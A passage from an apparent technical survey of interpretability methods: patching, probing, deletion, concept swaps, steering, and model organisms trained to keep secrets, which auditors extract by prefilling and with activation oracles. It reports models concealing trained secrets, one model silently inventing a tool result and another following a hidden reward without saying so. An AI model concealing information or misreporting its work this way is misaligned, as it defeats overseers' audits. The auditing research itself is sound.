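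### Backup components

Corrupting a state can have little effect even if the model normally relies on it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from two earlier studies that language models can compensate when researchers remove a component. When Wang and colleagues disabled the name mover heads in GPT-2 Small, other heads took over some of the copying.

Suppose one head normally adds 3 to the logit difference. A second head adds nothing while the first is working, but adds 2.5 when the first head's output is missing. Removing the first head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5, so the test measures a sixth of that head's normal contribution.

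This differs from having two active copies, because the second head does nothing in an ordinary run. Removing both heads would show the first one's role, but researchers rarely know in advance which components to pair. The 320 states in the earlier example form 51,040 pairs, and a model may have more than one backup. A large effect is good evidence that later layers respond to a state, but they may respond to it even when the effect is small.

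### States that the model never produces

A patch can also create a hidden state unlike any the model produces by itself. The later layers may then respond in ways they never do on real text. Causal tracing carries this risk because it adds random noise. Mueller and colleagues cite the argument that copying from a real prompt is safer, since each component then takes only values it would have on some input.

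Copying only part of a state weakens that protection. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this for a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from the centre and outside the circle. They show that the same problem arises for every shape of natural states except a box aligned with the coordinates.

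They also found that three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search, moved states away from the natural distribution in practice. This does no harm if the unnatural part of a state doesn't affect the later layers. But it can mislead researchers when the change activates a normally inactive pathway, particularly if the output then matches their hypothesis.

One remedy is to penalise unnatural states while training the patch. Grant and colleagues did this in a 7-billion-parameter model and reduced the divergence without losing accuracy. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) uses a simpler control, a placebo patch that inserts random states to check whether an effect comes from the intended information or from any disturbance to the model. A placebo can show that the model is fragile in general, but it is unlikely to hit the one unusual direction that a trained search has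 found.

### Two unrelated directions that look like one variable

Makelov and colleagues show how a search for directions can find such a silent pathway. Their example works in two dimensions. Imagine a component inside a model whose hidden state has two coordinates:

- Coordinate 1 is 1 for one prompt and −1 for the other, but no later layer reads it.
- Coordinate 2 affects the output, but it is 0 for both prompts.

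The component therefore plays no part in telling the prompts apart; the model does that elsewhere. Let the source state be $h_A = (1, 0)$ and the target state $h_B = (-1, 0)$. Patching along a direction $v$ of length 1 gives

$$h' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

If $v$ is the diagonal $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, the two dot products are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $-1/\sqrt{2}$. Their difference is $\sqrt{2}$, and multiplying it by $v$ gives (1, 1). The new state is

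$$h' = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

Coordinate 2 is now 1, so the output changes, and it looks as if the component stored the difference between the prompts and the later layers read it. But patching coordinate 1 alone has no effect, because the later layers don't read it, and patching coordinate 2 alone just replaces 0 with 0. Copying the entire state also has no effect, because it gives (1, 0), which leaves coordinate 2 at 0. The original patch changes the output because it uses the difference in coordinate 1 to move coordinate 2 to a value it never has on real prompts.

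A search for directions whose patches change the output most tends to select this diagonal, because patching along a direction at an angle $\alpha$ from coordinate 1 moves coordinate 2 by $2 \cos\alpha \sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees.

Makelov and colleagues tested whether this happens in a real model, using GPT-2 Small and the two-name task. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the order of the names, first among the neurons inside the layer 8 MLP and then in the residual stream after that layer. An MLP has more internal neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, so its output matrix must multiply some directions by zero, and these directions correspond to coordinate 1. The table shows the percentage reduction in logit difference from each patch (100% removes the model's preference for the right name) and the share of answers the patch reversed.

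| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All the MLP's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction behaves like the diagonal. It loses most of its effect without the unread part, and copying the whole MLP does nothing useful. The residual stream direction keeps most of its effect, so Makelov and colleagues consider it faithful. They also found an even stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the patch's success isn't evidence of what the MLP has learned.

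They expect the problem to be common. It can arise in any MLP that sits between two components when one sends a signal to the other through the residual stream, because the signal also passes into that MLP's neurons. They therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, which later layers can't bypass, and checking more than the final output.

### The case against calling it an illusion

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They see these directions as facts about the network's geometry and argue that good directions can fail the same test. Their example is a toy network whose three hidden neurons hold $(x, 0, x)$ and whose output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The third neuron carries $x$ to the output, so the direction (0, 0, 1) should pass. But when they remove the part of this direction that the output ignores, patching from $x = 5$ into $x = 1$ raises the output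 from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, which is 20% of the original effect.

This example is weaker than it looks. The remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has a length of about 0.45, and the size of a patch depends on the square of that length. If we rescale the direction to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, the patch gives exactly 5, although they expected rescaling to make the failure worse.

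They are still right that losing part of the effect is not enough to reject a direction. Real hidden states vary along directions that the next layer ignores, so a direction that faithfully tracks a variable will often include some of that variation. It helps to compare the direction's effect with that of the full patch, because copying the whole MLP had no useful effect on the two-name task.

They also object to the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction reversed only 4.2% of answers, compared with about 85% in their own work on another model, and they see this as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can make a trivial change look large. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the other name has the remaining probability, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that a single component rarely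 reverses an answer when several contribute to it, so a partial shift can still be significant. Both points are reasonable, and reporting both the logit difference and the share of answers reversed avoids the problem.

The two groups mostly agree about the residual stream. Wu and colleagues found a direction for name order there with an interchange accuracy of 70%, close to the 74.8% in the table. They traced it mainly to the attention heads in layer 8. No single head was enough, although removing heads 6 and 10 hurt most, which fits the earlier findings from path patching.

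### Where a fact sits and where an edit works

If patching shows where a model stores a fact, that should be the best place to change the fact. Meng and colleagues followed this reasoning and edited MLP weights to make a model give a new answer. Their edit adds a simple matrix to the MLP's output weights:

$$W' = W + a\,b^\top$$

The vector $b$ responds to the subject, and $a$ pushes the output towards the new answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) reported that such edits work whether or not the fact appears to be stored in the edited weights, so a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was.

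The two-dimensional example suggests why. Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and trained a direction for each pair in the MLP's neurons. Patching along this direction often made the model give the other fact's answer. The effect again disappeared when they removed the unread part of the direction, and copying all of the MLP's activations had almost no effect. They also proved that a weight edit of the form above can reproduce each such patch's MLP output at that token. In their tests, the edit and the patch had nearly the same effect on the model's predictions. An edit can therefore create a new route from subject to answer in a layer that never stored the fact.

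Wu and colleagues criticise this experiment because it trains and tests each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only make the model output the other answer. This is a strong objection to treating the direction as a variable in the model. It matters less for the point about editing, since an edit is also meant to change one particular fact.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

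Distributed alignment search uses a rotation, which assumes that the model stores variables along straight directions. Some variables may have a more complicated form, which a more flexible map than a rotation could find. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, researchers can match any network to any algorithm that solves the same task.

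The proof needs several assumptions, which the researchers consider mild. The most important are that different inputs produce different hidden states, and that every possible output is reachable from some hidden state. Under the first, a state identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can compute the algorithm's answer after the swap. Under the second, the map can then produce a state that makes the network output that answer. The map therefore computes the answer itself, and the network only has to convert the new state into an output.

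The researchers trained maps for the two-name task on Pythia models. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores throughout training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's actual ability at the task.

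Hewitt and Liang's large probe had the same problem when it memorised random tags. A flexible map can likewise learn the task itself, and its effect on the output doesn't rule this out. Testing on new material helps detect this, and the non-linear maps failed when the training and test sentences used different names. But the theorem concerns which maps exist, not which ones training can find with limited data, and good generalisation doesn't prove that the network uses the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises the related difficulty that several different algorithms can fit the same network.

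### Linear maps are not safe either

*Parasite Features* extends the problem to linear maps. Its example is a rule no English speaker follows, in which "the man" takes a singular verb and "the woman" takes a plural one. A competent model represents both the subject's gender and the verb's number, but it shouldn't connect them.

A linear map can connect two unrelated features, such as gender and verb number. In a made-up example, let $g$ be 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and let $n$ be positive for a singular verb and negative for a plural one. The state $(g, n)$ is $(1, 1)$ for "the man" and $(-1, 1)$ for "the woman". The map uses new coordinates $u = g$ and $w = n - g$, so $n = w + u$. For "the man", $u$ is 1 and $w$ is 0. If we replace $u$ with the woman's value of −1 and leave $w$ alone, $n$ becomes −1 and the model writes a plural verb.

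Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. It combines a direction that separates the inputs with one that steers the output, although the model never uses the first to set the second. The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described is a special case in which the steering direction is normally inactive. In a parasite feature, the steering direction can also be active on ordinary text, so keeping patched states close to natural ones may not prevent the error.

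A map of this kind, a rotation followed by a linear step in only two dimensions, gave strong control over the verb through the subject's gender when trained on Pythia 1B. Readers would reject a rule that the verb depends on gender, but the same method can also produce a false rule that seems plausible.

When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one from the units to the tens. A model might do the same, and the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues includes this carry as a variable to find. In Llama 3.1 8B, plain rotations could not reliably align with the carry, but the slightly more flexible map did. Using that map to swap in "no carry" from 18 + 11 changed the answer from 91 to 81. This is weaker evidence that the model computes a carry than it seems, because the researchers could also train maps that used the same distinction to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, which no carrying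 algorithm would do.

They then removed the two dimensions the map had found. The model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials, so the chosen dimensions may have contributed slightly. Sutter and colleagues call the small drop strong evidence, but not proof, that addition doesn't use these dimensions, because backup components could have hidden a larger loss.

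## Reading and intervening on the same representation

A study that reads information from a hidden state and then changes it can end in four ways.

| Can researchers read the information? | Does changing it alter the answer as predicted? | What this supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses the information for this task | The change may also have moved something related |
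| Yes | No | The model may not use the information for this task | Another copy may have survived the change |
| No | Yes | Later layers respond to this direction | The model may never use the direction in an ordinary run |
| No | No | Very little | The model may use the information in a form that both tests miss |

An intervention can easily change a model's output even when there was nothing to read beforehand. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues told a Claude model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked it to name the thought. When they added the Jacobian lens direction for "lightning" to the hidden states of the user's message, the model reported lightning, though nothing in the prompt concerned it. Later layers evidently respond to that direction, but the model had not been using it before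 the intervention.

### Deleting everything a probe can find

An early attempt to combine the two kinds of test came from Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*. They wanted to know whether BERT uses the grammatical information that probes find in it, so they deleted this information and checked whether BERT became worse at predicting words. To delete a property, they trained a linear probe for it and removed the probe's direction $\hat{w}$, scaled to length 1, from every hidden state:

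$$h' = h - (\hat{w} \cdot h)\,\hat{w}$$

They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its directions too, and repeated this until a new probe did little better than always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection. Deleting many directions can damage a model regardless of what those directions encode, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison.

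The table shows the results for the hidden states just before BERT's output layer. Without any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 tags) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
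| Part of speech (12 tags) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time, yet deleting the boundary information did not harm the model's performance. Deleting information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy by 32 points, while random deletions lowered it by fewer than five. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six is a small sample.

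The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret. BERT's hidden states have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves very little information, and random deletions did nearly as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output layer, to check whether they had removed more than they intended. Word accuracy recovered fully for the 12 tags, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so those deletions had also removed other information.

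The finding about phrase boundaries is also limited, because it comes from a test in which the words BERT was predicting were visible in its input. Most of BERT's training consisted of predicting hidden words. When the researchers hid the words, deleting information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for deleting random directions. BERT may therefore make slight use of phrase boundaries at this layer, and it may also use them in earlier layers, as the researchers suggest.

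### Changing the board in an Othello model

Deleting information shows only whether a model gets worse. A more demanding test is to change the information to a specific new value and check whether the output changes to match. Board games suit this test because the rules determine what the output should be.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs by enclosing them in a line. The model never saw a board or the rules. It had to predict a legal next move, and its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. A second version, trained without the games that began with just one of the four possible opening moves, still made only 0.02% illegal predictions, so the model was not simply memorising games.

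The researchers trained probes to report whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, but probes with one hidden layer had an error rate as low as 1.7%. To flip a disc, the researchers adjusted the hidden state in small steps until the probe reported the new colour:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{loss}(\mathrm{probe}(h),\,B')}{\partial h}$$

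Here $B'$ is the board with one disc changed, and $\alpha$ is the step size. They repeated the edit in successive layers at the last move, because attention would otherwise bring back information about the original board from earlier moves.

If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, for example, the researchers compared the model's top ten predictions with those ten and counted missing and extra moves. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that could never arise in a legal game. This is stronger evidence than a change in a single answer, because the researchers had chosen the edit to change the probe's reading, and the whole set of predicted moves changed accordingly.

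*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The model represents discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, not as black or white. The current player's discs are black on one move and white on the next, so a fixed weighted sum of the activations can't tell which discs are black. Linear probes trained on the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6% accuracy.

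These probes also made the edit simpler. Adding the "mine" direction flipped a disc and reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the "empty" direction erased a disc and reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. The earlier method, which used a non-linear probe, left 0.12 and 0.11 errors on the same tests. The linear probes for black and white had therefore scored low because of the researchers' choice of labels, not because the information was missing.

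A successful edit doesn't explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, late in a game, the model often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the one where probes could recover the full board. They suspect it also uses simpler rules when few squares are empty. Edits still worked in these positions, with an average of only 0.112 errors, so the model may combine several methods.

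Without the edits, reading the board would have been much weaker evidence that the model uses it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can read the board even from a single-layer Othello model, which has little computation left to use it.

### Why deleting one direction is not enough

Elazar and colleagues deleted directions until their probes failed. Many later studies delete only the one direction that a probe found. If the model's accuracy falls, they conclude that the model needs the information, and if not, that it can do without it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the information is usually still there after the deletion.

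For example, suppose a hidden state is (1, 1) when the company is Microsoft and (−1, −1) when it is Apple, and a probe uses only the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero gives (0, 1) and (0, −1). The old probe now fails, but a new one can identify the company perfectly from the second coordinate. If the later layers read only the first coordinate, the model's answer changes even though the hidden state still contains the information. If they read only the second, the answer stays the same, which wrongly suggests that the model doesn't use the information.

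Jiang tested this on small networks of several designs, including transformers. The networks learned to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones (parity), combine a series of permutations, or count how deeply brackets were nested. After Jiang deleted one direction, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. In a transformer that tracked brackets, the deletion reduced the model's accuracy by nearly a third, but the new probe still scored 100%.

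Jiang then kept deleting directions until probes failed or the total reached 100. For parity and permutations, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of accuracy. Deleting the whole set removed 78% to 98% of the models' accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and design, whereas deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 3.9%.

The size of this effect is unsurprising, because in these two tasks the probed property was also the answer the model had to give, and in most cases Jiang deleted it in the last layer, just before the output. It is more surprising that deleting one direction did not reveal even this dependence.

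Larger deletions are harder to interpret because the small networks have only 128 dimensions, and removing 100 random ones reduced accuracy on the bracket task by 31% to 64%. Removing 32 directions gives a clearer comparison for the transformer, whose accuracy fell by 83% with the probes' directions and 4% with random ones. In pretrained models with 768 dimensions, only 4 of 16 attempts removed the information completely within the limit of 256 directions. The method also removes only what linear probes can read. In one run on parity, a new probe performed close to chance after 23 deletions, but the network still solved the task perfectly.

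The layer where a probe works best may be the wrong place to intervene. On the bracket task, the probe for Pythia-160M was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 points.

### A placebo with a larger effect

Random directions are a weak comparison because most have little effect. A direction for a related concept is a harder test. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* describes such a comparison in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer that chooses moves without searching ahead. The study concerns absolute pins, in which a piece cannot move because moving would expose its own king to attack.

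A linear probe detected pins much better than the raw-board, untrained-model and random-label baselines. Changing hidden states along the pin direction also changed the model's value estimates. By the standards of most probing studies, these results would be enough to claim that the model uses pins.

The placebo was a direction for whether a king is in line with a piece that attacks along lines, such as a rook or bishop. This alignment is present in every pin, but also in some positions without one. At the same strength, the placebo had a larger effect than the pin direction, even though the two were nearly perpendicular. The model may therefore respond more to the alignment than to the pin itself, which a comparison with random directions would not have shown.

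The measured effect also depended on the choice of output. The model sorts values into ranges, and the intervention often pushed an estimate into a different range but rarely changed the model's recommended move. As with the logit difference, small shifts can make an intervention seem more important than it is.

### Moving the unstated step to an earlier layer

Activation transfer can also be paired with an intervention. In one example from Biran and colleagues, a two-hop question leads from the song "Imagine" to John Lennon and then to Yoko Ono. Using Patchscopes, they found that the early-layer hidden states at the song's title encoded Lennon. In the middle layers, information moved to the end of the prompt, and in later layers the last token's hidden state encoded Ono.

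Because the second hop may start too late, Biran and colleagues copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, a method they call back-patching. The information then goes through the layers in between a second time. This could correct up to 66% of the model's wrong answers.

That figure is an upper limit because it uses the best pair of layers for each question. With so many pairs tried, some may succeed by chance, as in the Patchscopes tests that tried every target layer. Back-patching also moves the entire state, so a corrected answer doesn't show that the representation of Lennon was the part that helped.

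### Swapping one concept for another

With the word directions of the Jacobian lens, researchers can exchange two concepts and leave the rest of the hidden state alone, as Gurnee and colleagues did with "spider" and "ant". Let $V$ be a matrix whose two columns are the lens directions for the two words:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

Multiplying the state by $V^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $V$, gives the amount of each direction in the state, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. If the state consists of 5 units of "spider", 1 unit of "ant" and an unrelated remainder, the new state has 1 unit of "spider", 5 units of "ant" and the same remainder.

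Gurnee and colleagues ran this test on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate step. The swap counted as a success only if the model's top answer changed to the correct one for the replacement. It succeeded on 54% of prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

After the swap, the model answered "6", although neither of the swapped directions was for that word. A lens direction is defined as one that makes the model more likely to output a particular word, so the definition alone would explain an answer of "ant" but not "6". The direction for "ant" might still contain a little of the direction for "6". To check this, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers themselves and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate steps worked earlier, by about 17%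 of the model's depth, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then computes how many legs it has.

They also compared the lens with probes. For each intermediate concept, they built a difference-of-means probe from prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They split each probe direction into a J-space part, made of a few lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the probe direction's variance. The table shows how often each swap produced the predicted answer on 90 two-hop prompts.

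| What they swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe directions | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe directions | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space part held at its original value | 6% |

Most of what the probe had learned about the concept therefore had little effect on the answer by itself, and much of that effect came from later layers rebuilding the concept in the J-space. A probe could score very well using the remainder alone, but researchers who intervened only along it would wrongly conclude that the model made little use of the concept.

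Swaps are less reliable when the lens barely detects a concept. In another test, the researchers swapped items such as France and China in prompts about capitals, languages and continents, and made similar swaps in prompts about months, animals and numbers. The answer expected from the swap ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the lens does not capture well.

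To test whether the J-space is necessary, the researchers deleted the ten most active lens directions at each token, except those for words the model was about to output. When they did this across a wide range of layers, accuracy on the two-hop prompts fell from nearly perfect to near zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Performance on maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps.

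### Used for one task but not another

Whether a model uses a piece of information can depend on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude short passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the lens direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". After the swap, Claude output "French" when asked to name the language, and its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text.

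Across eight passages, the lens detected "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks, so its readings did not show where the swap would work. Another representation of the language must guide the model's writing, and the swap did not change it.

A similar experiment shows that both tests can fail even when the model has the information. The researchers asked Claude to continue text with lines of a fixed width. Claude broke its lines at about the right place, so it must have had some measure of their length. Yet the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed nothing. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the first letter of that number, the swap changed "F" to "S".

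### Editing a description

Researchers can also use a natural language autoencoder to intervene, because its reconstructor turns text back into a hidden state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 with a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the hidden state at the line break after "grab it" already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

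To test this, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They passed both versions through the reconstructor $R$ and added the difference to the model's hidden state at the line break:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}), \qquad h' = h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Subtracting the two reconstructions cancels many of the errors they share. At a strength $\alpha$ of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some lines made little sense. Replacing the hidden state with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder trained at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. The choice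 of layer may therefore explain some of the failures.

The edit contained the word "mouse" and may simply have made the model more likely to say it. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than that of a random vector. This is evidence that the description had captured something about the reward that influenced the choice. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt and did not seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

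The rhyme edit also changed many words at once, so its success doesn't confirm any single claim in the description.

### Comparing the methods as ways to steer

*Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compares six ways to make language models mention topics such as coffee, yoga or San Francisco in reply to open-ended prompts. The methods are the logit lens, the tuned lens, sparse autoencoders, linear probes, steering vectors (average differences between hidden states of contrasting texts) and ordinary prompting. The tests used 210 prompts and four models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

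The lenses were designed only for reading, so intervening with them took an extra step. The researchers turned the hidden state into a score for each word, raised the score for the chosen topic and used a pseudoinverse to convert the scores back into a hidden state. They then checked whether the topic appeared in the next 30 tokens and had a language model rate the text's coherence.

Steering with the logit lens and tuned lens made the model mention the topic about 50% and 60% of the time, respectively, while keeping coherence within one point of normal. Sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors generally did worse and needed larger changes to the hidden state. Every probe had identified its topic with 100% accuracy on test sentences, but that did not make its direction good for steering. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the weaker results to spurious patterns in the probes' training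 data and inaccurate labels for the sparse autoencoders' features.

Asking the model to talk about the topic worked better than any of these methods. None of the internal methods worked consistently for more complex targets, such as religious language or replies in French. The logit lens couldn't be used for French because no single word in the vocabulary stands for writing in French.

The scoring favored the lenses, since a lens edit raises the score of the word that counts as a success. Bhalla and colleagues also found that sparse autoencoders and lenses pushed hidden states in nearly perpendicular directions even when both succeeded. Several different directions can therefore produce the same topic, and success with one doesn't identify the direction that the model normally uses. The prompts had no particular connection to coffee or yoga, so these experiments mostly added a concept that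 was absent. The results are useful for judging how well the methods steer a model, but they are weak evidence of which method reads hidden states most accurately.

A newer benchmark, AxBench (2025), also compares steering methods, and Bhalla and colleagues describe its results as similar to theirs. It introduced a supervised alternative to sparse autoencoders that learns a steering direction for each concept from labelled data. On Gemma 2 2B, this was the only method competitive with the lenses. The variable tests in Mueller and colleagues' *MIB* are more relevant to studying a model's own reasoning, because they check whether a swap produces the answer a hypothesis predicts.

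### What each method costs and when to use it

| Method | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lens | Which words is this state likely to make the model say? | Little or no training |
| Patchscopes | What can a model work out from this state? | A suitable prompt and a run for each transfer |
| Linear probe | Is one chosen property decodable? | Labelled examples and controls for giveaways |
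| Trained reader | What might this state contain, in sentences? | From about ten to several hundred GPU-hours of training, plus checks for false claims |
| Whole-state patch | Does the answer depend on this state? | Matched prompts and a run for each state |
| Swap along a direction | Does changing this concept change the answer as predicted? | A known direction and placebo directions |
| Repeated deletion | Can the model manage without anything linear probes can read? | Up to hundreds of probes, and damage to other information |

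For the question about Visual Basic, researchers would naturally start with a lens. If "Microsoft" appears in its output, they can intervene right away. If it doesn't, Patchscopes or a probe may still find it, especially in early layers. A trained reader makes more sense when nobody knows what to look for, such as when researchers are investigating strange behaviour.

Whole-state patches can then show which layers and positions affect the answer. They are useful even after a successful reading, because the layer that is easiest to read is often not the one where a change most affects the answer.

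The main test is to swap the representation of "Microsoft" for that of "Apple" and check whether the model outputs the name of Apple's chief executive. If it outputs only "Apple", the swap has made that word more likely without changing the reasoning. Swapping a related pair, such as two programming languages, is a useful control. If that swap changes the answer just as often, the result is not specific to the company.

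If the answer stays the same after the swap, the next step is to train a new probe on the altered states. If this probe can still decode Microsoft, the information survived, and the failed swap is weak evidence about whether the model needs it. Repeated deletion is the last resort because it takes the most work and does the most damage. If the model still names Satya Nadella after linear probes can no longer decode Microsoft at any relevant layer or position, it probably doesn't rely on a linear representation of the company, though it could still use a non-linear one.

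## Models with planted secrets

Researchers can test a swap of "Microsoft" for "Apple" because they know which company the prompt points to. Nobody has a known answer to check against for a hidden motive or an unspoken suspicion. One way to create one is by planting a secret, which means training a model to hold some information and keep it out of its answers. Researchers then check whether a reading method can find the information. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with laboratory animals.

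### A word, a belief and an encoded instruction

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built three families of these models. Each Taboo model plays the secret-word game, hinting at one word, such as "gold" or "moon", without writing it. The word doesn't appear in the training conversations, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

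The user-gender models learned from questions whose best answers depend on the user's gender, such as questions about health guidelines. Each model's training answers all suited the same gender, but the model also learned to deny knowing the user's gender. Models in the third family receive an instruction in Base64, which encodes text as letters, digits and symbols. They follow the instruction, for example by replying in Polish, without revealing it.

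Failing to read a secret from a model reveals little about the reading method if the model never learned the secret. Cywiński and colleagues therefore gave each model a task that requires the secret. For example, a Taboo model asked to give hints about any word should choose its secret word. All three families of models did about as well as ordinary models that had the secret written in their prompts.

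The researchers compared reading methods by giving each method's output to a smaller language model, the auditor, which had to guess the secret. They told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. Outputs from the original models, before the extra training, generally didn't help it. Encoded instructions were a partial exception, because the original model could already decode some Base64.

### Asking for the secret

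The auditor usually did better with the logit lens and sparse autoencoders than with the conversation alone. But the most effective methods needed no access to hidden states. In one, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In another, the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own. These methods worked more than 90% of the time for gender and encoded instructions.

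When the researchers demanded the secret word from the Taboo models, almost every method failed. Training had strongly suppressed the English word, and asking for it in another language helped. The internal methods had a further problem because a model can refuse without recalling the word, in which case there may be nothing in the hidden states to find.

Karvonen and colleagues later tested activation oracles on the same kind of tasks. In the Taboo task, they asked questions such as "What is the secret word in this text?" and the oracle gave the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier internal method. This comparison is approximate, because the earlier figure came from three secret words and the oracle's from 20. On encoded instructions, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method. The oracle was also easier to use, because it needed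 only one question for each task, which the researchers chose from two wordings, while the earlier methods needed up to four hand-tuned steps.

The oracle matched or beat the best prompting method on two of the three families. It did clearly worse on encoded instructions, where having the model complete a prefilled answer worked more than 90% of the time. These models may simply be bad at concealing secrets when their answers are prefilled. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, includes a procedure for writing answers that begin with a prefilled phrase and then avoid the secret.

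How reliably the secret can be recovered also depends on which hidden state is read. Bazzani and Mossing tested a natural language autoencoder on Taboo versions of Qwen3-8B. For six of the words, including "snow" and "ship", it revealed the secret more reliably from an early layer than from the layer it was trained on. It mentioned the secret word mostly when describing hidden states at the start of the assistant's turn, so averaging the hidden states over more tokens made the word harder to recover.

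In another test, the model had to do clerical work with a broken tool, and it sometimes invented a result without saying so. Here, averaging helped as long as it stayed within the invented passage, because signs of the invention were spread fairly evenly across that passage's tokens.

### The auditing game

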